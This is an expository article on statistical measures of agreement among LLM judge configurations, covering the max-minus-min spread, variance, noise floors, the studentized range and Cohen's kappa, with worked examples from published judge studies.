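# Agreement across judge configurations as a reliability check for LLM judges: the max-minus-min spread compared with other measures

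## What does it mean for judge configurations to agree?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, classifies or compares the outputs of other systems, usually other language models. Developers use LLM judges when no simple program can check an answer and human raters would be too slow or too expensive, such as when deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source or which of two chatbot replies is better. The quality the judge scores, such as faithfulness or harmfulness, is the metric, and each output it scores is an item.

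An item's score depends on both the item and how the evaluator set up the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effect of the set-up on scores in HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 requests for harmful behaviour. Zhang wrote twelve prompts around a single definition of harm and had one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use each prompt to classify the same responses from six language models. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses classified as harmful was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another.

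To find out how much a figure like this depends on such choices, an evaluator can score the same items under several set-ups and measure how well the results agree. The simplest measure is the highest result minus the lowest, here 24.2 percentage points. Before comparing it with other measures, it helps to define what a set-up includes and what should agree.

### The parts of a configuration

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, a paper about a software tool for auditing judges, define a configured judge as a tuple of five parts:

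$$J = (M, P, R, H, Z)$$

- $M$ is the judge model together with its sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words.
- $P$ is the prompt, which tells the model how to carry out the judgment and in what form to return it.
- $R$ is the rubric: the criteria and the meaning of each score.
- $H$ is the harness, the code that turns the model's raw reply into a verdict. (The paper writes it as κ, which is also the usual symbol for a coefficient of agreement.)
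- $Z$ is the verdict space, the set of verdicts that the judge may return. It can be pass or fail, a scale such as 1 to 10, or a choice between two responses.

A single call to the judge then produces

$$z_i = H(M(P, R, x_i, y_i)), \qquad z_i \in Z$$

where $x_i$ is the input that the tested system received and $y_i$ is what it produced. The model takes in the prompt, the rubric, the input and the output, and writes a reply; the harness reduces that reply to a verdict.

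A configuration is one complete choice of all five parts. Zhang uses the term more narrowly, for the judge model and its prompt. The harness can also matter a good deal, though many evaluators treat it as an implementation detail. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models compare pairs of chatbot replies, showing each pair in both orders. Their harness recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. One of the judges, GPT-6 Luna, gave different results in the two orders for about a fifth of the pairs, so a harness that kept only the first verdict would have produced noticeably different scores from the same replies.

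### The table of scores

Scoring every item under every configuration produces a table with one row per item and one column per configuration. The entry $s_{ic}$ is the score that configuration $c$ gives item $i$. All the measures of agreement use this table and differ only in how they summarize it.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judge models each score every item under three rubrics and two answer orders, so the table has 30 columns. Zhang's table has 2,400 rows because six language models each answer 400 requests. Each model's rows form a block, and its harmful rate under a given prompt is the average of that block in the prompt's column. Some cells are empty because 4.6% of the judge's replies in Zhang's experiment did not parse, and an evaluator has to decide whether to drop the affected rows or compare averages taken over slightly different items. The columns also need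 a common verdict space before anyone subtracts one from another, since a 4 out of 5 and a 4 out of 10 are different scores.

Calling the judge again with nothing changed gives a second reading from the same configuration, and the variation between such readings is run-to-run noise. Evaluators often report how consistent a judge is across repeated calls, and this figure is easily mistaken for agreement across configurations. Hassell and colleagues measured both. When their smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, compared pairs of search-assisted answers, repeating the call unchanged flipped only 0.3–0.4% of its verdicts, while edits meant to preserve the meaning flipped 13.8–16.0%. Repeated calls alone would not have revealed the effect of these edits. The edits can alter the items as well as the judge's instructions, so prompt wording alone may not account for the whole gap.

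Repeated calls to a judge hold the prompt's wording fixed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that anyone who deploys a judge commits to one phrasing and is left with whatever effect it has on the scores. Kishore (2026) illustrates the arithmetic in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated scores for 120 short texts, not scores from an actual judge. Five runs of any one configuration agree almost perfectly, at .91 to .94 on a coefficient where 1 is complete agreement. But the estimated reliability of a single score falls to .74 when other prompts and judge models are also counted as sources of error.

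Repeated readings are still worth taking as a baseline, because if two readings of the same cell differ as much as two neighbouring columns do, the difference between the columns may be only noise.

### Three levels of agreement

Configurations can agree on the score of a single item, on the average over a set of items, or on the ranking of the systems under test. Agreement at one level does not guarantee it at another, as two rows are enough to show:

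| Item | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of system X | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Output of system Y | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Configurations A and B both rank Y above X, but B's scores are two points higher on each item, so its average is 4.5 and A's is 2.5. A and C have the same average, 2.5, but they differ on both items and rank the two systems in opposite order.

Published results also show judges agreeing more on how systems rank than on individual outputs. In *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three judge models scored 32 systems' continuations of children's stories. The judges ranked the systems almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order throughout. But any two judges' scores for the same output differed by 1.0 to 1.4 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. *ProactBench* (2026) tests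 whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for. Its judges agree only moderately on single labels (0.35 to 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance) and better on which models are best (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89). Averaging over many items partly cancels disagreements about single items, provided those disagreements do not consistently favour one system.

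The opposite can also happen. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, two judges agree well on whether a response meets each criterion, with a kappa of 0.764. But when their verdicts are averaged into scores for 11 teaching competencies, the two judges' rankings of those competencies hardly correlate (0.196). There are only 11 averages, and a few different verdicts can reorder those that are close together. The benchmark's developers consider the criterion-level figure more informative. That is reasonable for someone who relies on the individual verdicts, but much less so for someone reporting which competencies are weakest.

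Agreement should therefore be checked at the level where the scores will be used. A filter that blocks individual replies needs agreement on items, a published harmful rate needs agreement on averages, and a leaderboard needs agreement on rankings. Rankings need extra caution because, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns, a wide mix of strong and weak systems raises the correlation even when a judge cannot separate the best few. Zhang's results fit this warning. The twelve prompts produced similar rankings overall, with a mean Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose harmful rates were close, swapped places from one prompt to another.

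### Matching, ordering and being right

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high to separate consistency from accuracy. Suppose someone carries this thermometer and a second one through every room of a house. If the second thermometer is accurate, the readings differ by two degrees in every room but put the rooms in the same order from coldest to warmest. Comparing the two thermometers cannot show whether their readings are right, since both might have come from the same faulty batch.

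Judge configurations differ in severity when one scores all items higher or lower than another by a similar amount. In the textbook's example, one judge awards 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, but both rank the models identically. Subtracting a constant corrects a severity difference, but it doesn't correct reordering, where configurations disagree about which items are better. Run-to-run noise is the variation in scores when the same configuration judges the same item more than once.

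One table usually contains all of these. When Hyeon and colleagues had judges score generated speech, the judges' average scores were 8.29, 5.87 and 4.66 out of 10, a large difference in severity. Their rankings of the 32 systems correlated at only 0.40 to 0.73, so the judges also ordered the systems quite differently, and correcting the averages would not have changed that.

Scores are right, or valid, if they measure what they are meant to measure. Validity cannot be calculated from the table, which holds only what the judges returned. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models and described stability under repetition as necessary but not sufficient for a good judge. The same is true of agreement between configurations, since configurations can share an error.

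### Checking without human labels

Although agreement cannot establish validity, it is useful to measure because evaluators often cannot compare the judge with people. They turn to LLM judges largely because human labels are scarce, and without those labels, as Han and Kim observe, the only check on a judge's conclusion is another judge. Han and Kim's own study had human votes for comparison only because it reused replies that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, had already voted on.

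A check without labels can also find real faults. If an evaluator would have been equally willing to use either of two configurations, and they give the same item a 2 and a 4, at least one of them is wrong. Matching scores could still both be wrong. Disagreement also doesn't show which configuration is at fault. Zhang concludes from the twelve prompts that the benchmark is under-specified, not that it is inaccurate, because one of the prompts may match the intended standard well.

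Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the label-free check first for a different reason. They introduce typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into a judge's prompt, and compare the judge with human raters only if its measurements stay consistent. If adding a line break changes a judge's scores, there are no stable scores to compare with a person's.

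All of this depends on the phrase "equally happy to use". Kishore takes the idea from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics concerned with how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Kishore requires alternative prompt wordings to convey the same rubric, scale and descriptions of each score. They may differ in the order of the descriptions, the role they assign to the model or the output format. A prompt that adds a criterion fails this test because it measures something different, so its disagreement with the original is not a sign of unreliability.

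Whether an edit should affect the score depends on what the evaluator means to measure, so it can't be settled by a statistic, and the answer can differ between evaluations for the same edit. Hassell and colleagues audited a judge that graded conversations from 1 to 10. Their tool did not treat response length as something that should leave the score unchanged, because the rubric gave credit for depth. It did treat the order of the rubric's criteria that way, since reordering them doesn't change what they require. Reordering moved 15.9% of the scores by more than the permitted one point, compared with 4.0% for plain repetition, which counts against the judge.

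Other cases are less clear. One rubric in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* makes any material factual error a ground for rejecting a response, while under the standard rubric the judge only has to choose the better or correct one. An evaluator could see the strict version as a clearer statement of the same standard or as a new standard. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which scores each item with five judges under six rubric conditions, tries to avoid this ambiguity by not allowing its rubric rewrites to add new constructs.

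Two rubrics that share a metric name may not be interchangeable. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) applies two rubrics to the same 199 hints from an AI assistant. One is the prompt from an earlier system called LlamaPIE, and the other is a reconstruction from that system's published definitions. Although both come from the same system, their scores correlate at 0.127. A single judge that scores the same items twice agrees with itself at 0.672, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The two rubrics are probably measuring different qualities, so a large difference between their scores may be weak evidence about how stable either one is.

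## How is the max-minus-min spread calculated, and how does it differ from variance?

An evaluator can subtract the lowest score from the highest for each item and then average these spreads, or average each judge configuration's scores over the items first and then subtract the lowest average from the highest. The two results can differ widely.

### Item spread and spread of means

In a table of $n$ items and $k$ configurations, the item spread is the highest minus the lowest score in one row:

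$$R_i = \max_c s_{ic} - \min_c s_{ic}$$

An item that scores 2, 4 and 3 has a spread of 2. Averaging over all the items gives the mean item spread:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

For the spread of means, the evaluator averages each column first, then subtracts the lowest average from the highest:

$$R_M = \max_c \bar{s}_c - \min_c \bar{s}_c, \qquad \bar{s}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ic}$$

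The table above for systems X and Y has rows of 2, 4, 3 and 3, 5, 2. The item spreads are 2 and 3, so the mean item spread is 2.5. The column averages are 2.5, 4.5 and 2.5, so the spread of means is 2.0.

The spread of means can never exceed the mean item spread. To see why, let $a$ be the configuration with the highest average and $b$ the one with the lowest. Then

$$R_M = \bar{s}_a - \bar{s}_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_{ia} - s_{ib}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i = \bar{R}$$

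The inequality holds because no two scores in the same row can differ by more than that row's spread. The two quantities are equal only if, on every item, $a$ gives the highest score and $b$ the lowest, possibly tied with others. If they are nearly equal, one configuration is harsher than another on almost every item. If the mean item spread is much larger, the configurations disagree in different directions on different items, and the disagreements cancel in the averages.

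The proof assumes that every configuration scored every item. Suppose there are two items, and every configuration would give the first a 1 and the second a 5. If one configuration fails to return a verdict on the second item and another fails on the first, their averages are 1 and 5. The spread of means is then 4, although the configurations never disagreed about either item.

With yes-or-no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, the item spread is 1 if the configurations' verdicts differ and 0 if they are all the same. The mean item spread is therefore the share of items without a unanimous verdict, and it can't be smaller than the spread of means. In Zhang's HarmBench study, the spread of means was 24.2 points, so the verdicts must have differed between prompts on at least roughly a quarter of DeepSeek V3's responses.

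### Dividing by the scale width or by the mean

A spread of one point is a fifth of a 0-to-5 scale and a hundredth of a 0-to-100 scale. Dividing the spread by the scale width, the highest possible score minus the lowest, gives a fraction between 0 and 1. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same division to the average gap between LLM judges' scores and people's scores. They treat a gap above 0.1, or half a point on a 0-to-5 scale, as poor alignment.

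Expressing the spread as a percentage of the mean makes sense for lengths or prices, where zero means none of the thing. Most judge scales have no such zero, so the percentage depends on how the grades are numbered. Scores of 2 and 4 on a 1-to-5 scale have a spread equal to 67% of their mean. If the evaluator relabels the same five grades 0 to 4, the scores become 1 and 3 and the percentage rises to 100%.

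Expressing the spread as a percentage of the mean is most misleading when the mean is close to zero. On a scale from −5 to 5, scores of −1 and 1.1 have a mean of 0.05, so their spread of 2.1 is 4,200% of the mean. With scores of −1 and 1, the mean is zero and the percentage is undefined. Low rates cause a milder version of the same problem. If two configurations report harmful rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, the spread is 100% of the mean, but if the evaluator counts safe responses instead, the rates are 99.5% and 98.5% and the spread is about 1% of the mean. A threefold difference in the harmful rate may well matter to some readers, and printing both rates shows it more clearly.

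### Spreads on different grading scales

Dividing by the width of the scale puts all spreads in the same unit, but the judge may not use every scale in the same way. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, the smallest spread above zero is a quarter of the width, while on a 0-to-100 scale it is a hundredth. On the shorter scale, a judge close to the boundary between two grades can therefore produce either perfect agreement or a sizeable spread.

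A larger problem is that the judge uses different numerical scales differently. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt, including the criteria, unchanged, and converted every score to a 0-to-100 range. If the scales were interchangeable, the converted averages would match. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they ran from 88.3 (for a scale from 0.3 to 0.7) to 98.0 (for a scale from −5 to 2), a spread of means of 9.7 points. On mathematics problems with known answers, the spread was 3.9 points. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of the individual converted scores were more than 10 points away from the score on the 0-to-5 scale. Some of those differences would presumably also appear if the judge used the 0-to-5 scale twice.

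Kim and colleagues found a likely cause in the raw scores. On the 0-to-5 scale, the judge gave the maximum 78.9% of the time. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 58.5% of the time, apparently because 7 is a rounder number than 7.2. Conversion turns 7.0 into 80 points and 5 out of 5 into 100, a 20-point difference between scores that may reflect the same assessment of quality. Telling the judge to give fully correct or excellent answers the stated maximum removed most of this effect on mathematics, where the share of scores more than 10 points off fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

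The choice between ordinary scales can also affect a judge's scores. Li and colleagues had six judge models score items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed, and mapped all the scores to the interval from 0 to 1. They measured each judge's agreement with itself across the three scales by an intraclass correlation, the share of score variance due to real differences between items. They used the absolute form, which is lower when a judge scores more harshly on one scale than on another. The average was 0.96 on MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, and 0.74 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. One small judge, Mistral 7B, reached only 0.48 on MT-Bench. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so part of the disagreement is run-to-run noise.

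A spread of a tenth of the scale's width may not reflect the same disagreement on a 0-to-5 scale as on a 0-to-100 scale, especially when judges score open-ended quality. To compare the stability of two metrics, an evaluator should score both on the same scale. If the evaluator is unsure which scale to use, the configurations should include different scales so that the spread includes the effect of that choice.

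### Equal spreads with different disagreements

The spread uses two scores and ignores all the others. Variance uses all of them. For one item with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and mean $\bar{s}$, the sample variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c=1}^{k}(s_c - \bar{s})^2$$

and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. The variance is also half the average squared difference between two configurations, taken over all pairs. Without the squaring and halving, this becomes the mean pairwise difference: how far apart two of the configurations are on average. Here are three items, each scored by four configurations on a 1-to-5 scale:

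| Scores | Spread | SD | Mean pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.29 | 1.67 |

All three items have a spread of 3. In the item with scores 2, 5, 5, 5, three configurations agree exactly, and an evaluator would want to look at the one that differs. In 2, 2, 5, 5, the panel is split evenly, which suggests that the rubric allows two readings. The SD and the mean pairwise difference both rank 2, 2, 5, 5 as the item with the most disagreement. The SD ranks 2, 5, 5, 5 second and the mean pairwise difference ranks it third, because squaring gives extra weight to its three large gaps.

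A given spread still limits what the SD can be:

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(k-1)}} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{R}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}}$$

The lower bound holds because the highest and lowest scores alone contribute at least $R^2/2$ to the sum of squared deviations. The sum equals $R^2/2$ when all the other scores are at the midpoint between them. The upper bound holds because no score is more than $R/2$ from the midpoint, and the sum of squares around the mean cannot exceed the sum around the midpoint. Only an even split of scores between the two ends reaches this bound, so an odd number of configurations falls just short of it.

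For a given spread across $k$ configurations, the largest possible SD is $\sqrt{k/2}$ times the smallest. With two configurations this ratio is 1, so the spread and the SD carry the same information. With four configurations and a spread of 3, the SD can be anywhere from 1.22 to 1.73. With twelve configurations and the same spread, it can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.57, so the spread alone gives much less information about the panel as a whole.

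Repeated runs of a real judge show the same ambiguity. *GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores computer-generated room layouts from 0 to 100, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The judge scored 12 layouts five times each, with nothing changed between runs. A layout by GPT-6 Astra had a spread of 16.2 points, and one by HY4 Preview had a spread of 15.0. The GPT-6 Astra layout had a mean of 87.6, a minimum of 74.9 and a maximum of 91.1, so the four runs above the minimum must all lie between about 89 and 91. The HY4 Preview layout's scores ran from 73.3 to 88.3, with the other three runs around the middle. The two spreads are nearly the same, but only the GPT-6 Astra layout has a single odd run to inspect.

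A simple extra check is to remove the one score whose removal reduces the spread most, then recalculate the spread. The scores 2, 5, 5, 5 and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 2, 5, 5 all have a spread of 3. After the removal, the first set's spread falls to 0, the second's falls to 2, and the third's stays at 3.

Organizational researchers, who often ask whether the members of a team give similar ratings, use a rescaled variance called the within-group agreement index:

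$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \sigma_E^2 = \frac{A^2 - 1}{12}$$

Here $A$ is the number of grades on the scale, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance expected if raters picked grades uniformly at random. An index of 1 means the scores are identical, and 0 means they vary as much as random picks would. On a five-grade scale $\sigma_E^2$ is 2, so the three items above get −0.13, −0.50 and 0.17. Researchers usually report negative values as 0, which would again give the lone dissenter and the split panel the same value.

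$r_{WG}$ depends heavily on the random picking used for comparison. If the same scores came from a ten-grade scale, $\sigma_E^2$ would be 8.25 and the three values would be 0.73, 0.64 and 0.80. LLM judges also don't use all grades equally often, as the judge that gave 5 out of 5 in 78.9% of cases shows. Two configurations that score this way will usually match even if their scores depend little on the items, and those matches will raise $r_{WG}$.

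### From control charts to prompt formats

Statisticians call the maximum minus the minimum the range, and factories relied on it long before anyone applied it to language models. With the control charts that the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, an inspector measures a few parts from the line at regular intervals and plots the average and range of each sample. A point outside the limits on either chart is a reason to stop and look for a fault. The range takes one subtraction, whereas calculating a standard deviation by hand takes several squares and a square root.

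*the lowdown on the range chart* (2025), on Michel Baudin's blog, calls the method an ingenious workaround for constraints that no longer exist. It also notes that the usual limits of three standard deviations contain 99.73% of the values on a chart of averages but not on a range chart. A range cannot fall below zero but can be unusually large, so its distribution is lopsided.

The range is useful for LLM judges because it is easy to interpret. It is in the units of the score, and it shows how much an evaluator could have changed the result by picking a different configuration from the set. Ease of calculation is not a reason to choose it, since software computes an SD just as quickly.

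Engineers also use ranges to test measuring instruments. In a gauge study, several operators each measure the same parts more than once with the same gauge. The variation between one operator's repeated readings corresponds to a judge's run-to-run noise, and the range of the operators' averages corresponds to the spread of means.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the range to the study of prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied the prompt format, such as whether a colon or a line break follows the word "Passage", and measured how accurately language models answered classification questions. They defined the performance spread as the highest accuracy under any format minus the lowest. With ten random formats per task, the median spread over 53 tasks was 7.5 percentage points, and for one model, LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy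 could vary by as much as 76 points. The models were answering questions that had an answer key. A judge's spread is calculated the same way but without a key, so the configuration with the highest average is not necessarily the best one.

Testing every format on every question would take too much computation. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, therefore uses half of a fixed budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and after each small batch of questions it shifts towards the formats that look most extreme. They warn that the spreads from ten formats are only lower bounds, because untried formats could be better or worse than any in the sample. The spread across any set of judge configurations is a lower bound for the same reason.

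### How the spread grows with the number of configurations

Adding a configuration can widen an item's spread or leave it unchanged but never narrow it, whereas the SD can rise or fall. For example, scores of 2 and 5 have an SD of 2.12. Adding two more scores of 5 lowers the SD to 1.50, while the spread stays at 3.

A simple model shows how fast the spread grows. Suppose an item's $k$ scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each score is then $\mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The mean $\mu$ cancels in the subtraction, and the lowest $Z$ is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it. The expected spread is therefore

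$$E(R) = d_2(k)\,\sigma, \qquad d_2(k) = 2k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\varphi(z)\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier $d_2$ comes from control charts. The quality-control notes by Maghsoodloo define it as the expected value of $R/\sigma$.

| Configurations | $d_2$ | Efficiency of the spread relative to the SD |
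|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.693 | 99% |
| 4 | 2.059 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.326 | 95% |
| 12 | 3.258 | 81% |

Going from 3 to 12 configurations nearly doubles the expected spread, even though the underlying disagreement, $\sigma$, stays the same. The expected spread keeps growing as configurations are added, but more slowly. $d_2$ is about 4.5 for 50 configurations and about 5.8 for 320, the number of formats that Sclar and colleagues searched when they tested GPT-3.5. Readers therefore need to know the number of configurations to interpret a spread.

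Dividing a spread by $d_2$ gives an estimate of $\sigma$ and makes spreads from different numbers of configurations roughly comparable. Suppose one evaluator reports a spread of 1.2 from three configurations and another reports 2.0 from twelve. The estimates of $\sigma$ are 0.71 and 0.61, so the twelve configurations probably disagree slightly less than the three, despite their larger spread.

In *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014) recommend the same division to medical reviewers who need an SD from a trial that published only its lowest and highest values. Their method replaces a rule of thumb that divides the range by 4 whatever the sample size. That rule is about right for 27 values, but for three configurations it would give less than half of the true $\sigma$.

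The efficiency column compares estimates of $\sigma$ based on the spread and on the SD of the same normally distributed scores. An efficiency of 81% means that the variance of the SD-based estimate is 81% of the variance of the spread-based one. With up to five configurations, the two estimates are almost equally precise. With twelve, the spread is about as informative as an SD from ten, which is a modest loss for an evaluator who can run twelve.

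Real configurations break the assumptions behind $d_2$. Judge scores are discrete and bounded, and prompts with similar wording tend to produce similar errors, so scores from twelve light paraphrases may have a smaller spread than scores from three different judge models. An evaluator with a full table of scores can compare a panel of twelve with a panel of three without assuming normality, by computing the spread for each of the 220 possible sets of three configurations from the twelve and averaging the results. The average still depends on which twelve configurations the evaluator started with.

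### How much spread noise produces on its own

Some spread would appear even if all the configurations were identical. Suppose an evaluator runs one configuration $k$ times on every item and treats the runs as $k$ configurations. Each score is the item's long-run average plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected item spread is then $d_2(k)\,\sigma$, and scoring more items does not reduce it.

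Averages behave differently. Every column contains the same items, so the differences between items cancel when the evaluator subtracts one average from another. What remains in each column average is noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the expected spread of means is

$$E(R_M) \approx d_2(k)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The noise floor is the max-minus-min spread expected between the mean scores of identical configurations. With 12 configurations, 100 items and noise of 1 point per score, it is 3.258 × 1/10, or about 0.33 points. The mean item spread from the same scores would be about 3.26 points, ten times as large. An average spread of three points per item can therefore come from configurations with no systematic differences.

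The cancellation works only if every configuration scores the same items. If each configuration scored its own random sample of 100 items, and the items' true scores had an SD of 2, the expected spread of means would rise from 0.33 to about 0.73.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the noise comes from items whose label changes between calls. Suppose 40 of 400 responses are so borderline that the label is a coin toss, and the other 360 always get the same label. The expected spread between 12 harmful rates is then about 2.6 percentage points, so a spread like the 24.2 points in the HarmBench example would need some other explanation.

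If the configurations' true averages vary with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected spread of means is about $d_2\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$. To remove the noise, an evaluator should therefore subtract the square of the noise floor from the square of the observed spread, then take the square root. Analysts of gauge studies make the same correction when they separate differences between operators from the operators' own inconsistency. With an observed spread of means of 0.50 and a noise floor of 0.33, the corrected figure is $\sqrt{0.50^2 - 0.33^2}$, or about 0.38, whereas subtracting 0.33 directly would give 0.17.

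The GREP repeats are a good test of the theory at the level of items, because the five runs differ only by noise. Cao and colleagues report a median SD of 2.9 points per layout, and multiplying that by 2.326 gives a predicted spread of 6.7. But the SD of five values underestimates $\sigma$ by about 6% on average. Correcting for that raises the prediction to 7.2, which matches the median spread they observed. The match is partly luck, because the formula applies to averages, not medians. Over all 12 layouts, the average spread is 2.41 times the average SD, compared with the predicted 2.47.

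However, the assumption of equal noise is wrong. The SDs of the 12 layouts range from 0.4 to 7.3 points, far more than chance would produce with five runs each. The noise in an average depends on the mean of the squared SDs, so the noisiest layouts contribute the most, and the relevant $\sigma$ is about 4.2 rather than the median of 2.9. Cao and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.3 points for an average over ten layouts and conclude that differences of less than about 4 points between two models are within the noise.

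With 1,000 items instead of ten, the noise in the averages almost disappears. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. Ten agent set-ups each rebuilt 1,000 figures, and a GPT-5.4 judge scored each slide three times on a 100-point rubric. A single slide's score had an SD of 3.0 to 3.8 points across the three runs, but no set-up's average moved by more than 0.4 points. From those SDs, the formula predicts a spread of 0.16 to 0.20 points between three averages. The ten observed spreads average 0.27 points, a little above the prediction, because an average of SDs from three runs understates $\sigma$.

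Switching judges had a much larger effect. For every set-up, Qwen3.6-27B's average score was between 6 and 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's. Scoring more slides would not shrink that gap, because it comes from a difference in severity rather than from noise.

To decide whether a particular spread of means is larger than noise would produce, an evaluator can use the studentized range, which divides the spread by the estimated noise in a single average:

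$$q = \frac{R_M}{s_e/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_e$ estimates $\sigma$. Statistical tables list how large $q$ must be for a given number of configurations, so the test accounts for the larger spread that a larger panel has by chance. For twelve configurations and plenty of data, $q$ exceeds 4.6 only 5% of the time if the configurations have the same true average. In the example with 100 items and noise of 1 point, that corresponds to a spread of means of 0.46. For three configurations, the critical value is 3.3.

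One way to obtain $s_e$ is from repeated calls, in which case the test checks whether the configurations differ on these particular items by more than run-to-run noise. The other is from what is left in the table after subtracting each item's average and each configuration's average. That remainder includes reordering as well as noise, so the test then checks whether the difference would be likely to persist on new items of the same kind.

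The three GPT-5.4 runs in *ReFigBench* show how sensitive the test is. Averaged over all ten set-ups, the runs scored 69.30, 69.23 and 69.10, a spread of 0.19 points. Even with a high estimate of 4.5 points for $s_e$, the noise in an average of 10,000 scores is only 0.045, so $q$ is 4.3, above the critical value of 3.3. The third run seems to have been slightly harsher, though only the sampling differed. A fifth of a point is too small to matter on a 100-point rubric, so an evaluator should consider the size of a spread as well as the test result.

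With a small sample, even a much larger gap may not be statistically significant. Cao and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 judge six of their layouts, and its scores averaged 4.8 points higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. With two judges, the studentized range test is equivalent to a paired t-test, and $q$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times $t$. Here $t$ is 1.88, so $q$ is 2.66, below the 3.64 needed for significance with six layouts. Most of the difference came from one layout, on which the judges were 16.8 points apart.

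## Why correct agreement for chance, and when does the correction mislead?

Two configurations can agree on most items even if their labels have nothing to do with the items. If each labels a random 5% of responses harmful and the rest safe, they will give the same label about 90% of the time. Percent agreement, the share of items on which two configurations return the same verdict, therefore means little without a baseline.

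Chance agreement also depends on which verdicts the judge may return. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran GPT-4 in two configurations. One compared pairs of answers, and the other graded each answer separately, so that the winner could be worked out from the grades. On the first turn of each conversation, the two configurations agreed 97% of the time when both named a winner, but 70% when ties counted as a third verdict. Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second.

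The examples below use two sets of 100 responses, each labelled by configurations A and B:

| | Skewed set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 0 | 45 |
| Both say safe | 90 | 45 |
| Only A says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says harmful | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is 90% and the mean item spread is 0.10 in both sets. The spread of harmful rates is zero in both, because A and B each label 5% of responses harmful in the skewed set and 50% in the balanced one. But of the responses A labels harmful, B agrees on 45 of 50 in the balanced set and none of five in the skewed set.

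### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to separate cases like these. The calculation starts with the observed agreement $p_o$, here 0.90. For each label, the evaluator then multiplies the share of items to which A gives that label by the share to which B gives it. The sum of these products is the chance agreement $p_e$, the agreement to expect if someone shuffled one configuration's labels among the items. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

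$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the balanced set, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. In the skewed set, $p_e$ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is then −0.005/0.095, or −0.05, slightly worse than shuffled labels would give.

Kappa can also be written in terms of disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

With two configurations and yes-or-no verdicts, $1 - p_o$ is the mean item spread, and $1 - p_e$ is the mean expected after shuffling. Kappa therefore compares the observed spread with the shuffled spread. The observed spread of 0.10 is a fifth of the shuffled spread in the balanced set (0.50) and slightly more than the shuffled spread in the skewed set (0.095).

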